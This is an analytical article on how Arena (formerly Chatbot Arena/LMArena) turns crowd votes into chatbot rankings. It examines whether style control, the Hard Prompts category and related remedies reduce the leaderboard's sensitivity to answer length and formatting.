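# Hard-prompt categories, expert subsets and task-specific arenas: do they make crowd rankings of chatbots less dependent on style?

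## How do crowd votes become a ranking, and where does style enter?

Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. The operators compute a leaderboard from millions of these choices. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and a company that grew out of the Berkeley project now runs it as Arena.

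In June 2026 the site's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. By October the company claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. AI developers widely cite the rankings.

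A known weakness of the votes is that visitors tend to prefer longer answers with more headers, bold text and lists. Features like these, which can change without changing an answer's content, are called style. The operators have tried several ways to make the ranking reflect content instead, and judging those attempts requires knowing how votes become a ranking.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The procedure has barely changed since *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. The site suggests no prompt, so visitors ask whatever they like. The system draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both until one seems better. The names appear only after the vote, and Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still gives this order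 in November 2026.

Most battles are short. The 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, and the average answer was 269 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 200 words. A voter in those months would usually have asked one question, looked at two answers of a few paragraphs each, and voted.

Arena excludes some votes from its leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators tightened two filters in July 2025. One reduces the number of frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of submitted votes, and the other drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removes under 4%. In September 2025 they added a filter for users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. None of these filters addresses the reason for an ordinary vote, so one cast after twenty minutes of careful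 checking counts the same as one based on a glance at the layout.

### From votes to Arena scores

Win percentages alone would make a poor ranking, because models face different opponents. In the early data GPT-4-Turbo had met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, while Gemini Pro had met Llama-2-13B in only 30. Chiang and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. (It is a close relative of the Elo system in chess, which the site used at first.) Each language model $i$ has a single strength $\xi_i$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

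$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

The operators then look for the strengths that give the smallest total penalty across all recorded votes. The penalty for each battle is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual result. If the current strengths give A a 64% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.45 if A wins and 1.02 if B wins. Since July 2025 the operators have also weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that new and retired models are treated more equally with popular ones.

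Published Arena scores are these strengths on a more readable scale. Under the usual Elo convention a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

where $S$ is the Arena score. A lead of 100 points then means odds of $10^{0.25}$, or about 1.78 to 1, which is a win rate of 64%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

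| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would change none of them. This is why the demonstration in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source package behind the leaderboard, can put Gemini 2.5 Pro on top with 1124 points while the leader of the live table in November 2026 has 1526. Gaps also add up, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This is convenient, but it reduces everything a model can do to one number, even though a model may be good at code and poor at verse.

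Voters declined to name a winner in about a quarter of the battles involving the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard. When Arena excludes these ties, the two models' scores rise from 1526 and 1522 to 1550 and 1547. Ties presumably pull the scores of neighbouring models together.

### Ranks and ties

Another batch of voters would have produced slightly different scores, so each score comes with a confidence interval. LMArena's sample code uses 95% intervals. The operators used to compute them by resampling the votes many times, but in July 2025 they switched to a closed formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. More votes narrow the intervals. On 18 November 2026, Arena ranked one Google model first at 1526 ± 10, after 4,273 votes, and another second at 1522 ± 5, after 20,779. The second model had about five times as many votes and an interval half as wide.

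A model with a four-point lead is expected to win barely more than half the time, and those two intervals overlap almost entirely, so it is unclear which of the two models is stronger. The leaderboard therefore gives each model a rank spread next to its rank. LMArena defined a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst as one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The bottom of the November leader's interval is 1516. Only the second model, whose interval reaches 1527, and the third, whose interval of 1511 ± 6 reaches 1517, extend above that, so the leader's spread is 1 to 3. Two models tie if their spreads overlap.

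LMArena now ranks models by score alone, and no two models share a rank. The older method showed only the best rank a model could have, which allowed ties. In October 2025 LMArena's *Text Arena* still listed two Anthropic models together at number 1. LMArena dropped this method because it favoured models with few votes and therefore wide intervals. In the November table, for example, a model from the institute Ai2 with 819 votes scores 1321 ± 21 and has a rank spread of 225 to 295. Just above it, a Meta model with 29,775 votes scores 1322 ± 5 and has a rank spread of 250 to 280. The older method would have ranked the Ai2 model 225th and the Meta model 250th, placing the Ai2 model 25 places ahead even though its score is lower and less precisely measured.

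These statistical methods account only for chance, not for a taste that voters share. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one uses more elaborate formatting and wins 57% of their battles for that reason alone. The fit gives that model 50 extra points, and a million more votes would only make the estimate of that advantage more precise. In the November table, 50 points separated rank 1 from rank 33.

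### Why a vote may go to style

Chiang and colleagues randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, to judge the answers again. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and were told to check facts carefully with outside resources such as search engines. Each pair of answers took them 3 to 5 minutes on average. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

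The paper presents these figures as a sign of decent votes, which seems fair for models so far apart. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, one expert even agreed with the crowd more often than with the other expert. But the experts, who judged carefully, favored the stronger model more than the crowd did. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes and 87% to 89% of the experts'. Treated as plain win probabilities in the score formula, these rates put the two models about 250 points apart for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the experts. The sample is small, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the crowd also saw a smaller gap than the experts did against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

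Arena visitors aren't paid to spend five minutes checking answers with a search engine. They may also lack the knowledge to judge the answers themselves, since people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. But they can immediately see length, headings, bold type and tidy lists without any expertise. A voter who can't tell which answer is right can press "tie", but can also choose based on these features.

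This last step is an inference, because Chiang and colleagues showed that voters miss errors but did not test what decides the vote instead. Agreement between the crowd and the experts does not rule out an effect of style either, since both groups may share a bias toward well-formatted answers.

The gap between two models also depends on the prompt. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to score gaps of nearly 590 points and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough estimates, and a judge from the GPT-4 family may be biased, but the pattern is plausible. When two models recommend films about equally well, even a mild preference for one layout over another can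 decide the vote.

Arena has found that factors other than the answers influence its votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles. In the resulting votes, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did any model from the same organisation as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each advantage to the Bradley-Terry fit to keep these biases out of the scores. Arena's *FAQ* indicates that style control works the same way, with added terms for the differences in style between the two answers.

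### What the remedies are for

Voters can have good reason to reward style. Numbered steps, for example, make an installation guide easier to follow. But style can also mislead, as when a long answer gets a drug dose wrong and its confident headings and polish lead the voter to trust it. Only misleading style calls for a remedy, and vote counts alone cannot separate the two cases. A remedy that reduces the total influence of style may therefore discard some good judgments about clarity.

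Four remedies are in use or under discussion. The Hard Prompts category counts only battles whose prompts a language model has labelled as demanding, about a third of the total. Arena Expert, which LMArena launched in November 2025, counts only battles on the 5.5% of prompts that qualify as expert-level, and a stricter version would count only votes from people with established knowledge of the field. In separate arenas for coding and web development, voters judge software, which they can often try out, instead of the prose they judge in the general arena. Arena-Hard-Auto replaces voters with a language model, which judges answers to a fixed set of difficult prompts, and uses a statistical correction to offset the model's own stylistic bias.

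Two questions apply to each of these remedies. The first is how much style sensitivity remains, meaning how far the ranking would still move if the answers kept their content and differed only in style. The second is how much the remedy reduces the number of votes, which widens intervals and produces more ties, and how much it narrows the range of tasks, languages and users that the ranking represents. Style control bears on both questions. It can measure the style sensitivity that remains after filtering, and because it can run on all the votes at once, it gives up fewer votes and less coverage than a filter, so it is the alternative that any filter has to beat.

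## How can the pull of style on a ranking be measured?

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's Claude models in general ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, addressed both puzzles that August in *Does style matter?*, which added the style of the answers to the regression that computes the ranking. The group called this method style control, and several other voting platforms have since copied it.

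### The regression

Measuring the pull of style starts with the Bradley-Terry fit, a logistic regression with one row of data per battle. The outcome is 1 if the model on the left won and 0 if the model on the right won. Each model on the leaderboard has a column, which holds +1 if the model was on the left in that battle, −1 if it was on the right and 0 if it did not take part.

Style control adds four columns, for the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens), lists, headers and bold text. Raw differences would mislead here. Twenty extra tokens are barely noticeable between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but they double an answer of 20. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the sum of the two counts:

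$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $f$ is the number of tokens, lists, headers or bold elements in an answer. For lengths of 520 and 500 tokens $d$ is 0.02, and for 40 and 20 it is 0.33. LMSYS then standardises these values, so that one unit of each feature equals one standard deviation of $d$ across the battles. This puts length and headers on a common scale. With $z$ for the standardised differences, the chance that A wins becomes

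$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The $\xi$ are still the models' strengths, and the $\gamma$ are the style coefficients. The regression estimates both together from the same votes. If two answers do not differ in style, every $z$ is zero and the formula reduces to the original. A lead in a style-controlled table therefore converts to a win rate in the same way as before, but that win rate applies to answers with equal style.

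The regression can separate a model's strength from its habit of writing at length because no model always writes at the same length. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B and usually wins. The regression attributes A's wins to strength if A wins just as often when its answer happens to be short, and to length if the wins cluster in battles where its answer is long.

### What the coefficients mean

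LMSYS fitted the features in three combinations. "Markdown" is the notation with which chatbots produce lists, headers and bold text.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong and one gives an answer that is one unit longer, with the same formatting, the odds that the longer answer wins are $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28 to 1, which is a win rate of 56%. In Arena points, the advantage is $400 \times 0.249 / \ln 10$, or about 43. Against a model that is 30 points stronger, the longer answer would still win about 52% of the time. A one-unit advantage in lists adds only 5 points, in headers 4 and in bold text 3.

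A gain of 43 points would cover most of the distance between first place and 33rd in Arena's November table. But few models hold a one-unit advantage on average. If the standard deviation of $d$ for length were a third, for example, one unit would mean an answer twice as long as the other. A model that averages half a unit more than its opponents gains about 22 points.

Adding length to the fit lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, while adding the markdown features barely lowers the coefficient for length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so in a fit without length, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown had only second-order effects.

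Data from another arena make that division of credit look less certain. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When they fitted length, formatting and several measures of language together, a one-unit advantage in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11.0%, and a one-unit advantage in length raised them by 8.3%. (These figures can't be compared with LMSYS's, because the units here come from standardising the raw difference between the answers.) When bold text was the only feature in the fit, it raised the odds by 27%, so adding the overlapping features removed more than half of its estimated effect.

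The coefficients were even less stable in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where visitors compared assistants that ten AI agents had trained. The paper used LMSYS's four features and its normalisation. In the first round, with 795 usable votes, bold text had a coefficient of 0.223 and length had one of 0.169, with a 95% interval that included zero. In the second round, with 1,096 votes on retrained versions of the same assistants, length had a coefficient of 0.394 and bold text −0.007. This probably happened because the features occur together so often that a thousand votes are too few to separate their effects, not because voters stopped noticing bold text. The estimate of style's combined effect is therefore more reliable than the split between features, at least in small samples. On Arena itself, where samples are far larger, LMArena (2025) found the coefficients "fairly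 stable" over time.

### Three yardsticks

Style coefficients, rank changes and experiments on style can all help researchers judge whether a remedy has made a ranking less dependent on style. They measure different things and can give conflicting results.

The style coefficient within a subset of votes is the easiest measure to obtain. An analyst fits the regression only to battles on hard prompts, for example, and compares the length coefficient with the one for all battles. A smaller coefficient suggests that voters give length less weight on hard prompts. But a coefficient standardised within the subset can also shrink because $d$ varies less, as it does if both models write long answers to nearly every hard prompt, even though voters react to a given difference as before. The coefficient measures how votes vary with style, while the effect on the ranking also depends on the gaps between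 models. If hard prompts double those gaps and the length coefficient stays at 0.25, the same advantage in length moves a model past fewer rivals.

An analyst can measure style's effect on a ranking directly by computing the leaderboard with and without style control and comparing each model's rank. When LMSYS did this in 2024, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. These shifts depend on the coefficients and on how far each model's style differs from that of its opponents. Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but eight when it controlled for markdown alone. The markdown coefficients were small but still affected Opus's rank, presumably because it formatted its answers much less than its rivals did.

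Rank changes can exaggerate the effect of style, however. Five models shared sixth place in the uncontrolled table, so a small change in score could drop one of them several places. In the French data, the ratings with and without the full adjustment correlate at 0.93, yet 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. Changes in points are a useful check on rank changes. Rank changes can also miss a strong preference for style. If every developer trained its models to write answers of the same length and format, switching on the control would leave the ranking unchanged, however strongly voters preferred long answers.

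Neither measure shows that style caused a vote. Showing this, and so measuring style sensitivity itself, requires an experiment that changes an answer's style but not its content. The simplest would remove the headers, bold text and bullet marks from an answer and randomly assign voters to see either the plain or the formatted version.

Suppose voters choose between two versions of the same answer and pick the longer one 56% of the time. A test with about 500 votes, a tiny fraction of what Arena collects, would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Small effects require far more votes. Detecting the effect of a one-unit advantage in bold text, a 50.5% win rate according to LMSYS's coefficient, would take nearly 90,000.

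Results from restyled answers would also need careful interpretation. Removing markdown leaves the words intact, but lengthening an answer adds text. If that text is padding, the experiment measures how much voters like padding. Voters who see two versions of the same answer can judge only by style, so they may give it more weight than they would in an ordinary battle. Restyling one answer in a normal battle between two models would be more realistic, but it would take more votes because differences in content add noise.

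### When the longer answer is better

The most serious objection to style control is that length and quality often go together. LMSYS raised it in the original post with the example of a reasoning question, where a model that writes out its steps produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. If a voter checks the result and picks that answer because it is correct, the vote still counts as a win for the longer answer and raises the length coefficient in the regression. Style control then lowers the score of a model that habitually writes out its steps, even though doing so makes it more accurate.

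The separate column for each model only partly solves this problem. It prevents the regression from crediting length merely because stronger models tend to write more, but it cannot account for differences in quality between two answers by the same model, which are exactly the differences the length coefficient relies on. The coefficient could also understate how much voters like length. If models ramble when they do not know the answer, long answers will lose some votes on their merits.

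In ranking models for its own leaderboard, Scale AI controlled for loading time as well as length and markdown (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Users tended to prefer the model that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they unconsciously took the wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd place to 7th. But a thinking model is slow because it does extra reasoning before it answers, and Scale AI found that Claude's thinking versions beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for the delay may therefore also remove some of the benefit of the reasoning.

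Huang and colleagues report another result that is hard to interpret. One of their assistants, trained by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens, or perhaps 45 words, in the first round. After the agent had seen the votes and retrained it, the median was 508 tokens. With style control, the assistant went from 207 points behind a reference model from NVIDIA to 35 behind. The votes fit two explanations. The longer answers may have contained information that the short ones lacked, in which case the control rightly left the improvement in the score, or a single coefficient for length may be unable to remove the whole advantage of such a large change.

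Another approach is to look at battles between models of similar strength. In an analysis published on his own website, Andy Liu (2026) used the 140,000 battles that LMArena released in July 2025. He tried to predict the winner from 11 features of the text, such as word count, bold text and hedging phrases, without any information about the content or the models. Across the 98,000 battles he could use, the prediction reached an AUC of 0.656, which means it ranks a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

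If style only reflected which model was stronger, it should not predict the winner between equally strong models. In battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the AUC for style fell to 0.585, but style still predicted the winner better than the models' win rates did (0.53). The weight on word count dropped by 76%, however, which suggests that much of the raw advantage of long answers comes from stronger models writing more.

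An AUC of 0.585 is closer to guessing than to reliable prediction, so it is too weak to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Two models with the same overall win rate can also give answers of very different quality to the same question. The result makes it less likely that style merely indicates which model is stronger, but it does not address LMSYS's reasoning example.

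If style control mostly removed a distraction, the adjusted scores should agree better than the raw ones with the results of tests that have known right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their raw and adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measure capability better. This is the most direct check so far, but it does not refute the method, because benchmarks also miss some abilities and may have little to do with an everyday question in French. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side and treating the difference as a measure of how sensitive the ranking is to presentation, without assuming that the adjusted one is truer. That seems the right way to interpret style control in general.

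Randomised experiments would settle much of this. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running some on factors such as length and markdown. Eight months later its successors still described their work as observational, and Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 lists no such experiments. The French study is also observational.

### Features outside the list

The regression can remove the effects of only those style features that someone has counted. If voters reward any other style feature, its effect stays in the model's estimated strength and is mistaken for substance.

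The operators tried once to extend the list, in April 2025, when Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone into five classes from very negative to very positive and told it to ignore the user's messages. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. These raw win rates do not account for which model wrote the answer, and the effects were much smaller in the regression. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043, against 0.238 for length. Emojis had practically no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004.

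Chen and colleagues report that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. That comparison applied all the controls at once, so length may account for much of these changes. It can also be hard to decide what counts as style, as the results for tone show. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A rude answer to "roast me" follows the instruction, but a control for tone would treat part of its success as style.

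Vocabulary seems to matter more than tone. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, a statistic that hardly depends on answer length. A one-unit advantage in this variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, more than bold text or length did in the same fit. This effect equals about 27 points, and Arena's four features would not capture it. It is less clear whether variety should count as style, since readers may like varied wording for its own sake, or the variety may come from an answer that covers more ground and repeats itself less.

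Other arenas choose which style features to measure to suit their users. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare answers to medical questions, counts length, headers, lists and bold text in much the same way as LMSYS, but also records whether an answer contains citations. A clinician may be impressed just by seeing a citation, or may follow it and check the claim. As with length, the votes alone do not show which happened.

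### Where Arena uses style control

At first, style control was an option that visitors could switch on. According to Huang and colleagues, it has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, when the site relaunched as LMArena. In its relaunch announcement, LMArena listed style control among the site's features but did not mention a change of default.

Arena applies style control to only some of its leaderboards. When it released their history as a public dataset in 2026, the text, vision, search and document arenas had versions both with and without the control. The leaderboards for web development, images and video had only a version without it. In today's default view, the Hard Prompts ranking and the overall text ranking both already hold the four features equal. To see the effect of the choice of prompts by itself, one has to switch the control off in both.

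Search is the exception among the four. On 6 August 2025, LMArena launched a leaderboard for models that search the web. Twenty days later it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for that leaderboard because, according to Arena's changelog, style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and LMArena wanted to study those effects before correcting for them.

This step would have been unnecessary if only the coefficients differed, since the operators could have estimated new ones from search votes. The features themselves may mean something different in search. A longer search answer may cite more sources, and someone who asks for five hotels may want a list. Huang and colleagues also excluded web-search battles from their ratings, because answers built on search results and citations differ in style from ordinary chat answers. Hard prompts, expert prompts and code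 could differ from ordinary chat in the same way, so a coefficient estimated from all battles may over- or under-correct the votes in each of these subsets.

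## Do votes on hard prompts depend less on style?

LMSYS opened the Hard Prompts category in May 2024, three months before it introduced style control. Users had shown growing interest in harder tasks, and the announcement did not mention style. But after GPT-4o-mini ranked high that summer, Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* named the site's harder categories as one way to get a more dependable signal.

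Counting only votes on hard prompts did not move GPT-4o-mini down the ranking. In August 2024 the model shared 4th place on hard prompts, compared with 6th place overall. It fell to 11th in both rankings only when LMSYS added style control.

### How a prompt qualifies

Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, set out seven yes-or-no questions about a prompt:

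- Does it ask for a specific output?
- Does it cover a specific domain of knowledge?
- Does it have several levels of reasoning, components or variables?
- Does it require active problem-solving?
- Does it call for creativity?
- Does it require technical accuracy?
- Does it relate to real-world applications?

Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered these questions for more than a million prompts. Each yes earned one point, and prompts with six or seven points, about 20% of the total, went into the category. The model judged only the prompts, and the ranking still came from visitors' votes.

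One published example asks for a hydroponic solution for home-grown lettuce, with exact quantities of every nutrient. It qualified as a hard prompt with a score of six, missing only creativity. Another, which asks for ten different sentences that end with the word "apple", was excluded because it scored only three, for specificity, creativity and real-world application.

The category leans towards technical tasks because a prompt can miss only one of the seven criteria. Every admitted prompt must therefore meet at least one of the two rarest, problem-solving and complexity. Four of the five admitted examples met every criterion except creativity. The fifth, which met all seven, asks for a Python script whose lines rhyme when read aloud. The real-world criterion excludes very little. Only "hello" failed it among the ten published examples.

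By July 2025 the operators had replaced the labelling model with DeepSeek-V3. They chose it by comparing candidates against reference labels from four larger language models, counting a prompt as hard if at least two of the four labelled it hard. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that recall, the share of hard prompts that the classifier finds, rose from 0.487 to 0.599. Precision, the share of admitted prompts that are hard, rose from 0.772 to 0.791.

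Together with the accuracy figures of 73% and 77%, these numbers imply that about 41% of the test prompts were hard by the reference standard. For every 1,000 prompts, that means roughly the following:

| | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts admitted | 200 | 246 |
| Hard prompts missed | 211 | 165 |
| Other prompts admitted | 59 | 65 |

The old classifier therefore missed more hard prompts than it found, and the new one still misses two in five. It probably misses borderline cases, so the category covers the prompts that most obviously look hard. If the misses were random, the ranking would lose votes but stay unbiased. Some of the misses may also come from the lenient reference standard, which needs only two votes out of four to label a prompt hard.

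Prompts wrongly classified as hard matter more for the question of style, because they make up about a fifth of the category and dilute any difference between hard prompts and the rest. Suppose length had a coefficient of 0.10 on truly hard prompts and 0.25 on all others. A regression fitted to the whole category would then give a coefficient of about 0.13.

Difficulty also seems harder to recognise than subject matter. DeepSeek-V3 identified maths prompts with a recall of 0.898 and a precision of 0.832. *Chatbot Arena Categories* (Li, Chiang and colleagues) includes among its examples of hard prompts a question about the best temperature for a windowless office at 50% humidity, which few people would call difficult.

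### Can voters check the answers?

The case for the category rests on the idea that a task with a checkable result leaves less room for style. If one answer is right and the other is wrong, the layout shouldn't matter much. At the other extreme, two replies to "hello" differ in little except style, and filtering by difficulty removes such prompts. (LMSYS had already thinned out the most common greetings and other repeated prompts across the whole leaderboard, which removed 8.6% of the votes.)

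But none of the seven criteria covers whether the voter can check the answer. The prompt for ten sentences ending with "apple" did not qualify, although anyone can check the answer in a few seconds. To check the lettuce recipe, a voter would need to know plant nutrition or grow some lettuce. In another admitted prompt, a user wants to send a home server's email over a 4G connection and everything else over the ordinary line. The user had already tried several guides without success, and testing two more sets of instructions could take an evening.

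A third admitted prompt asks for the integral of $e^{-x^2}$ over the whole real line. The result, $\sqrt{\pi}$, is easy to look up, but the user also asked for a detailed step-by-step explanation, so a longer answer may follow the instructions better.

Voters may even rely more on style when the questions are hard, if most of those questions come from people who can't judge the answers. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that the share of hard prompts rises during the school year, and suggested that students were asking about their homework.

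Voters who could check an answer may not bother. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in criticising unpaid voters, describes a battle in which the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, which takes a minute to work out. A single battle picked by a critic can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a wrong answer can win even when voters could easily check it.

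Difficulty thus makes errors matter more and also makes them harder to notice. The votes have to show which effect is stronger.

### Ranks with and without style control

When LMSYS introduced style control, it published ranks with and without it, both for all prompts and for hard prompts. Nineteen models appear in both tables. These are some of them:

| Model | All prompts | All, with control | Hard prompts | Hard, with control |
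|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Athene-70B | 16 | 17 | 11 | 7 |

Across the 19 models, style control changed a model's rank by an average of 2.7 places for all prompts and 2.3 for hard prompts. This is weak support for the hypothesis. Half of the difference comes from Grok-2-mini, which fell twelve places overall and eight on hard prompts. Nine models moved further in the overall table, seven moved further on hard prompts, and three moved equally far. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus, which had helped prompt the debate, both moved further on hard prompts.

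Tied ranks make even this small difference uncertain. In 2024, models with overlapping intervals could still share a rank. The hard category had about a fifth of the votes, which makes the intervals more than twice as wide and ties more common. With style control on, seven of the 19 models shared 7th place on hard prompts. The same seven ranged from 6th to 17th in the overall table. A change in score that would have moved one of them several places overall could therefore leave its rank on hard prompts unchanged. The average rank change would probably have been smaller on hard prompts even if voters had cared about style just as much.

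Counting pairs of models avoids some of this problem. The 19 models form 171 pairs. In the overall table, the two models had different ranks both before and after style control in 143 pairs, and the control reversed the order of 20 of these (14%). On hard prompts, it reversed 15 of the 127 such pairs (12%).

In each table, 14 of the reversals were GPT-4o-mini or Grok-2-mini falling behind another model. The other 17 models had six reversals among themselves overall and one on hard prompts. The ranking of the larger models may therefore depend less on style when the prompts are hard, although the seven-way tie hides much of what happened in the middle of the ranking. Hard prompts made no visible difference for the two small models, which gained the most places from style.

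If hard prompts made voters rely less on style, the uncorrected ranking on hard prompts should resemble the style-controlled overall ranking. Of the 20 pairs of models that style control reversed in the overall table, switching to hard prompts reversed one and tied four. The other 15 stayed in their original order. Grok-2-mini, for example, still ranked above Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Athene-70B.

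This test treats the style-controlled ranking as correct, although style control may also have removed some real differences in quality. But if the two small models deserved their places because their longer answers were better, the hard-prompt ranking would be accurate because it kept the advantage of long answers, not because it reduced it.

LMSYS also controlled for length alone and for markdown alone. Controlling for length changed ranks by an average of 1.8 places overall and 1.6 on hard prompts. Controlling for markdown changed them by 3.1 and 2.1. People with hard questions may care less about headers and bold text but still prefer longer answers, which would make sense because hard questions often need long answers. With so many ties and so few models, the pattern is only weak evidence for this.

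### Style coefficients by category

Ties do not distort style coefficients. LMArena charted these coefficients for each category in its 2025 data post but did not print the values. It did release the votes in a public dataset. Each record includes a label for whether the prompt counted as hard and the token and markdown counts required for style control, so anyone can estimate the coefficients.

A good way to do this would be to fit hard and other prompts together. The part of the regression that determines A's chance of winning would then be

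$$\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k (\gamma_k + \delta_k h)\, z_k$$

where $h$ is 1 for a hard prompt and 0 for any other. The $\gamma_k$ are the style coefficients on other prompts, and each $\delta_k$ shows how much the coefficient changes when the prompt is hard. The strengths $\xi$ would also need separate values for hard and other prompts. Otherwise the style terms could pick up differences in what the models are good at. The style differences $z$ need the same units for both groups, so that a change in the coefficient reflects the voters and not the spread of answer lengths.

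Comparing hard prompts with the rest also shows the difference more clearly than comparing them with all prompts, because the full set includes the hard ones. In the 2025 data, 37% of prompts counted as hard. If length had a coefficient of 0.15 on hard prompts and 0.25 on the others, the coefficient for all prompts would be about 0.21, and the difference would shrink by more than a third, from 0.10 to about 0.06.

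The dataset is probably large enough to detect a fall in the length coefficient from 0.25 to 0.20. It has about 136,000 battles, so around 50,000 should involve hard prompts, and voters will have picked a winner in roughly 36,000 of those. That many votes would give the coefficient a margin of error of about ±0.02, or somewhat more because the style features overlap. Liu analysed the same dataset, but he fitted his style features to all the prompts together.

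The closest published estimates sort prompts by topic instead of difficulty. They come from *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui 2025), a preliminary economics paper that uses this dataset and an earlier one from summer 2024, nearly 242,000 battles in all. In its model of voters' choices, the value of each feature of an answer can vary with the prompt. Bold text, tables and structured lists helped an answer most when users wanted information or practical guidance.

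Caoui also estimated how much users gained from the improvement in chatbots between July 2024 and July 2025, and separated the gain from more capable models from the gain due to tone, readability and formatting. Capability was measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can handle. It accounted for 71% of the gain in coding and 68% in maths. In practical guidance it accounted for 56%, assuming that users pick the best model for each question.

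These results support the idea that style matters less for technical questions, but the percentages describe what improved in a particular year, not how a voter weighs two answers. Caoui also measures capability for each model as a whole, so if a voter chooses a long answer because it is better, his method can count that choice as a preference for length, as style control can.

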